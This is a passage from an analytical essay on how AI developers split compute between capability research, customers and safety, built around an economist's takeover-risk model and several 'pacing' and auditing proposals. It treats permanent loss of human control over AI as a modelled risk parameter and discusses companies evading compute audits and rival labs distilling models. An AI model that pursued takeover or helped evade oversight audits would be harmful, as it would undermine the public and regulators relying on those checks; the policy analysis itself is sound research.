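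The comparison changes when customers are waiting for the chips. If the $18,000 is what the compute cost Anthropic, the company could have sold that compute for about $122,000 at the average revenue per serving dollar. At that value, the agents recovered only 0.8 points per $1,000, less than the researchers did. If the compute is instead valued at twice the contract price for replacement chips, the agents recovered 2.7 points per $1,000, still more than double the researchers' figure. If the $18,000 already reflects the prices customers pay, the table's figure needs no correction.

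The average rate of progress also doesn't show how the pace varied. The last few points of a gap are usually harder to close than the first, so two researchers with a month might have needed more than four times the pay to match the agents. But a single good idea might have got them there much sooner, and one project isn't enough to tell which would have happened.

The project is also weak evidence about problems without a clear score. Its result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so researchers would have to do more testing at that scale, which could take far more than $18,000 of compute. A useful safety result therefore probably costs much more than this one did.

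If agents' hours were divided the same way as their compute, 12% of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would supply enough hours for about 100 such projects a day. At $18,000 each, those projects would cost about $660 million a year, nearly all of the company's estimated spending on safety compute. Long before it reached 100 projects a day, Anthropic would probably run short of safety problems that a program can score reliably. People would have to find those problems and check that a high score meant a safer model, and an extra hour of their time might be worth more than many extra hours of agent time.

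## Who gives up compute when safety gets more

Safety gets about 6% of research compute at Anthropic. A developer that wants to give it a larger share must either rent more accelerators or take them from its customers or its capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out whether taking them from customers or from capability research costs less. The answer depends mostly on whether customers could use the compute that capability research will eventually stop needing.

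### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, during which the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so a use that gets a constant share still gets more compute over time.

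A regulator can change the shares of compute to make a catastrophe, which in the model means that people permanently lose control of AI, less likely. It may reduce customers' service by at most a fixed amount, and it may delay each level of capability by at most 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the compute lowers the speed to 71% of its original level. The speed is also proportional to a measure of the current model's ability, because better models do research faster. That measure rises tenfold over the period.

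Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. When safety gets 5% of compute, the developer learns enough to halve the risk about every eight months. Tripling that share to 15% shortens the halving time only to about six months, because returns to safety compute diminish quickly.

Part of the risk builds up every month that a dangerous model is in use, so slower research increases it by lengthening that period. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slower research doesn't change this part directly, but it gives safety researchers more time to prepare. If H is the total risk added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

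The value customers get from the service also rises with the square root of their compute, so the last unit adds half as much value as the average one. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% takes away 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value they get.

### What halving research does

If the regulator halves the research share to 25%, research runs at 71% of full speed. If the stock of compute never grew, the 18-month period would last 1.41 times as long, so the developer would finish in 25.5 months, 7.5 months late.

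The delay is shorter because compute keeps growing. With compute doubling every six months, its square root doubles every 12 months, so the research done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed, that comes to 1.83 by month 18. At 71% of the speed, the sum has to reach 1.41 times as much:

2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × 1.41, so t = 22.1 months

The developer finishes 4.1 months late because it does the last part of its research with more compute than it would have had at full speed. The model's capability does not affect the calculation, since each step in capability starts from the same model whether it happens early or late.

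### Taking a point from customers or from research

If safety gets compute that would have served customers, customers get somewhat less service during the takeoff period, but no capability is delayed. Moving compute from capability research to safety hurts customers later, because better models arrive later and capability research takes longer to end and free up its compute.

Gan considers two extremes for that released compute. In one, customers can use all of it, and their share rises to 95%. In the other, they can use none of it and stay at 45%. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when safety already has 14.8%, capability research has 50% and customers have 35.2%. The percentages are converted from the model's own units.

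| Source of the extra point | Fall in total risk (H) | Service customers lose | Fall in risk per 1% of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released compute | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 4.8% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Taking a point of compute from capability research always reduces risk more than taking it from customers, because it also delays the end of the period by about three days, which leaves more time to learn. But that delay causes a large loss if customers are going to get a great deal of extra compute at the end. The loss is the same from either source when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the frontier is finished. If they can use more, taking the point from customers loses less, and if they can use less, taking it from capability research does.

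### What an 11.5% sacrifice buys

In the main case, the regulator may take 11.5% of the service that customers would have received during the takeoff period. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8% and customers' share falls to 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

The regulator can do better by giving safety more compute at the start. In one version, safety gets 26% and customers get 24% until the developer is 30% of the way to the final capability, then the shares return to 5% and 45%. This lowers the probability to 52% for the same total loss of service. Adjusting the shares in 12 steps lowers it to 51%. Adding safety compute early works better because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less when the fleet is small and the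 models are weaker.

"Early" refers to capability, and progress is slowest at the start. By the model's equations, the first 30% of progress takes about 12 of the 18 months. Customers would get little more than half their usual share of compute for a year, although the fleet would grow enough to return them to their starting amount after five or six months.

If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same 12-step plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases the total risk H falls by about half.

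Timing matters more here than who gives up the compute. Compared with giving safety a constant share taken from customers, better timing lowers the probability by 6.7 percentage points. Letting the regulator cut research as well lowers it by at most 2.9 points, and by nothing if customers can use all the released compute. With larger sacrifices, research has to give up compute in every case. Once customers have lost about 30% of their service, they have only 22% of the compute left, and the loss from each further point taken from them is too large.

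### The judgments behind the risk numbers

Gan takes the 75% from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the summer of 2026 for slowing AI development. AI Futures Project gives its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It supposes that an 18-month takeoff at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

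Gan reinterprets the 40% as the result of an initial 12-month pause and uses it to set how much safety research achieves each month, which makes safety research very productive. If it were only a tenth as productive, a point of compute taken from capability research would reduce risk less than a point taken from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning. It would then be better to take compute from customers even if they could use none of the released compute.

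The model also assumes that the danger ends when the frontier is finished. In one test where the danger continues, the recommended rule for an 11.5% sacrifice leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. So the fall from 75% to 51% isn't a forecast of what more safety compute would achieve.

The comparison between capability research and customers as sources of compute is more robust than the probabilities. Lowering the full-speed probability to 25%, or even 5%, leaves the threshold at 63.5%, and letting danger continue raises it only to about 66%. The threshold depends more on how quickly the value to customers rises with compute. If that value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold rises to 240%, so capability research should always give up some compute. If the exponent is 0.75, the threshold falls to 43%, and customers should give up compute in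 both extremes.

Evidence on prices points towards the first case. Gan cites estimates that when token prices fall by 1%, sales rise by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. Customers who respond so weakly gain little from extra compute, so delaying it does little harm. Taken literally, those estimates put the threshold at about 60,000%. But the square root is a choice about how to value the service, and the model includes no prices or revenue that could correct it. The model also can't show whether the developer, its customers or taxpayers would bear the cost.

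Another simplification is that a single developer obeys the regulator, while the rival is only a deadline. A real rival might speed up, copy the developer's models or take its customers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months if they couldn't draw on American advances. A slowdown would leave them less to draw on, so the American lead would probably shrink by less than the length of the delay. That argument applies to a country that slows all of its labs, but not to one American lab that slows while the others carry on.

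A regulator who commits to fixed shares of compute before knowing how safety research works loses almost nothing as long as that research doesn't also advance capability. If it might, the commitment can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would. Gan finds it more valuable to know whether safety research advances capability than whether it is unusually weak.

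### Is Anthropic's 73% a research share?

At the starting shares, research has 50% of a developer's compute, so cutting it by one point removes a fiftieth of it. When research has a larger share, each point is a smaller fraction of it, so the delay is shorter. Gan calculates that capability research should give up as much compute as customers can use later if the research share is above 64%, and that all the extra compute for safety should come from customers if the share is below 42%.

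At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. Gan compares this with the 64% and concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research.

The 73% overstates research's share, however, because it includes up to 7% for free users. They belong with customers in this model, since they value the service too. Removing the full 7% leaves 66%. If safety gets 6% of that, capability research has about 62%, just below the point at which the answer changes. Excluding Claude's use by Anthropic's sales and legal staff would lower the figure further.

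On the other hand, the 66% is a minimum, and it is a share of money, while the model divides accelerators. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%, but omits this qualification from the paper's conclusion. Anthropic's accounts show at most that the company is close to the 64% threshold, which depends on an assumed square root.

Some estimates for other years are higher and others are lower. For 2025, Gan cites about 60% for Anthropic and about half for OpenAI. At both levels, the answer depends on how much of the released compute customers could use.

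A separate argument in the paper doesn't depend on the 73%. Anthropic tells investors that customers want more compute than it has, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". It therefore turns down sales to keep compute for research, which suggests that it values the last hour of compute it spends on research above the revenue from selling that hour. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic much more than the public. A regulator who ignored the benefit of staying ahead and counted the risk of capability research would want less of it than the company chooses.

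### Proposals to move compute out of capability research

Recent proposals for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the frontier, would move compute out of capability research, with much of it going to customers. AI Futures Project suggests the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, including training, experiments and the agents that support them.

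The safety compute would have to be "transparent", meaning that a company would publish the results and code of everything it ran on that compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety. A company that did capability research on this compute would pay for it and share the benefit with all its competitors. Publication could also make the work less useful, since a company might keep its best models and methods out of experiments it had to publish. AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it after working out the rules.

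Dean and Larsen made a similar proposal in November 2026, based on regular public disclosure. They illustrate it with invented figures for two companies, one that isn't pacing and one that is. The table compares these figures with the constant-share version of Gan's main case. The last row is what remains after the first two rows.

| Share of compute | Gan, 11.5% sacrifice | Dean and Larsen, no pacing | Dean and Larsen, pacing | AI Futures Project minimums |
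|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| Serving customers | 35% | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Safety and everything else | 15% | 15% | 29% | 25% |

Dean and Larsen's "everything else" includes idle chips and safeguard classifiers. If 7% of the chips stayed idle, and the classifiers' share grew with customer traffic from 4% to about 10%, the pacing company would have about 12% left for safety and other research that doesn't advance capability, three times as much as before. Customers would get 32 of the 46 percentage points taken from capability research, far more than safety would.

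The proposals treat customers so differently because their aims differ. Gan looks for the way to get a given amount of safety with the smallest loss. AI Futures Project sees slowing capability as the main safety measure and serving customers as a harmless use of the compute. The proposals also start from different compute shares. Dean and Larsen's unpaced company has 66% of its compute in capability research, just above the 64% at which Gan's rule always takes compute from research.

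If research speed scales with the square root of compute, as in Gan's rule, cutting research from 66% of compute to 20% would slow it to 55% of its speed and delay the end of an 18-month takeoff by about seven months. The minimums from AI Futures Project would cut research further. The group assumes that safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute, for a total of 10%, which would mean a delay of about 12 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, so keeping these minimums for the whole takeoff could use up most of the American lead.

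IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a milder, conditional version. The government would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold. Incentives would encourage a company to move compute and staff to customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences against AI-enabled attacks only after it crossed that threshold. This plan gives up less if the danger never appears, but the government would have to agree on a threshold and detect in time when a company crosses it.

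### Checking the split

Any minimum share depends on a company reporting its compute honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, checked by a third-party auditor. The company would estimate the disclosure's error rate and describe about 30 non-capability projects, picked at random and weighted by compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports.

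They don't think basic logging would be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, and its research would go about 14% faster than the auditors believed.

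Companies would have to change how they keep their accounts to show which workloads lose compute when safety gets more. Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its filing as Gan quotes it. The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers internal controls and independent auditors, but it sets no amount of compute for safety and doesn't address who should give it up.

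### Selling the freed compute

If a regulator ordered a developer to stop training, the developer would still owe rent on its committed compute and would get neither research nor revenue from the idle accelerators. If the regulator let it use them to sell inference from existing models, the developer would earn revenue in place of doing research.

The extra revenue depends on the price the extra customers would pay. Anthropic spent at most 34% of its compute bill on serving customers, including free users, in the first half of 2026. If it had spent 51%, as in Dean and Larsen's pacing example, it could have served 1.5 times as much traffic. The table assumes that paying and free use would have grown equally. Elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

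| Customers' response to price | Price cut needed | Extra revenue, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough customers already waiting at current prices | None | $8.1 billion |
| Elasticity of 2 | 18% | $3.7 billion |
| Elasticity of 1.1 | 31% | $0.6 billion |

Slower research would delay new models and the sales they bring in. At 55% of its usual speed, a developer would take about 11 months to finish a model that normally takes six. If the model adds as much in sales as Opus 5.5, up to $0.8 billion a month, the five-month delay costs about $4 billion. Over those 11 months, the freed compute would bring in about $7 billion at an elasticity of 2, but only $1 billion at 1.1. The gain and the loss are equal at an elasticity of about 1.5.

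This comparison is rough. Later models would slip further behind schedule, which adds to the cost. But Anthropic's revenue has grown a lot since June, so the same percentage increase would now bring in more money.

If an industry-wide rule led every frontier lab to sell far more inference at once, prices would fall further than if only one lab did. But each lab would lose fewer customers by delaying its models, because no other lab under the rule could offer something much better. Chinese labs might still pick up some business. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose revenue but doesn't assume that it would go to Chinese ones.

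The $8.1 billion case requires a long queue of customers. Anthropic had one for much of 2026, but by December some companies were renting out servers they didn't need. A rule that moved a third of every fleet to customers would add much more supply to that market and lower prices, which would help customers but hurt the labs that were supposed to be compensated.

### How the exchange could go wrong

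Some clusters can't readily serve customers. As Gan notes, Anthropic warns in its filing that it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change, and this could happen with compute built for training. The problem is worst for chips that the serving software doesn't support yet, though a developer could rent those out instead. In October, startups were so short of compute that some signed with unreliable suppliers, according to Hindustan Times. But a startup that rents a training cluster may use it to train models, which wouldn't count toward AI Futures Project's minimum because that only covers inference for outside customers.

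Serving customers can also contribute to capability research. A developer can train on its records of customers' conversations, or pay an outside company to generate training data with the developer's model and buy back the results. AI Futures Project would ban both and have auditors inside the companies check compliance. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability research if it serves customer traffic that the company trains on.

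In their example without pacing, the customer traffic used for training takes up 2% of all compute, about a tenth of what goes to customers. If customers' share rose to 51% and the same fraction of their traffic were used for training, that traffic would take up about 5% of all compute, a quarter of what the pacing company is allowed for capability research. The company could stop training on the traffic, but it would then lose what it learns when customers correct its model.

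Customers may do AI research too. A coding agent that writes software for a bank can also write training code for a startup, so some of the compute that a developer takes from its own research would go to other people's research. The frontier would still slow if these customers had too few chips to train a leading model. The larger danger is that a developer arranges for a friendly company to do its research and then buys the ideas, which a ban on buying data wouldn't cover. Auditors would have trouble detecting this, because Dean and Larsen's logs leave out the transcripts of customers whose data the developer has agreed not to keep.

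Some customers are rival labs, sometimes using false names. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in September that Alibaba had run a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. More capacity for customers would make such campaigns easier to hide. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut by 90% to 99% the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on Claude's outputs, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

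The freed compute also remains available for research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a different proposal, in which AI Futures Project calls for an international agreement to slow AI for years. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. If compute grew a hundredfold before the agreement collapsed, the takeoff would be about 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

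A domestic slowdown would be shorter. If compute grew fourfold during one year of limits, as it does in Gan's model, the same rule would make the later takeoff about 2.6 times as fast. AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff but considers this a smaller problem for domestic limits, which it doesn't expect to last long. Selling the compute does little by itself to reduce the danger, because a developer can move chips from customers to its own agents within minutes. Long contracts that guarantee customers capacity would help, since the developer would have to break them to get the chips back.
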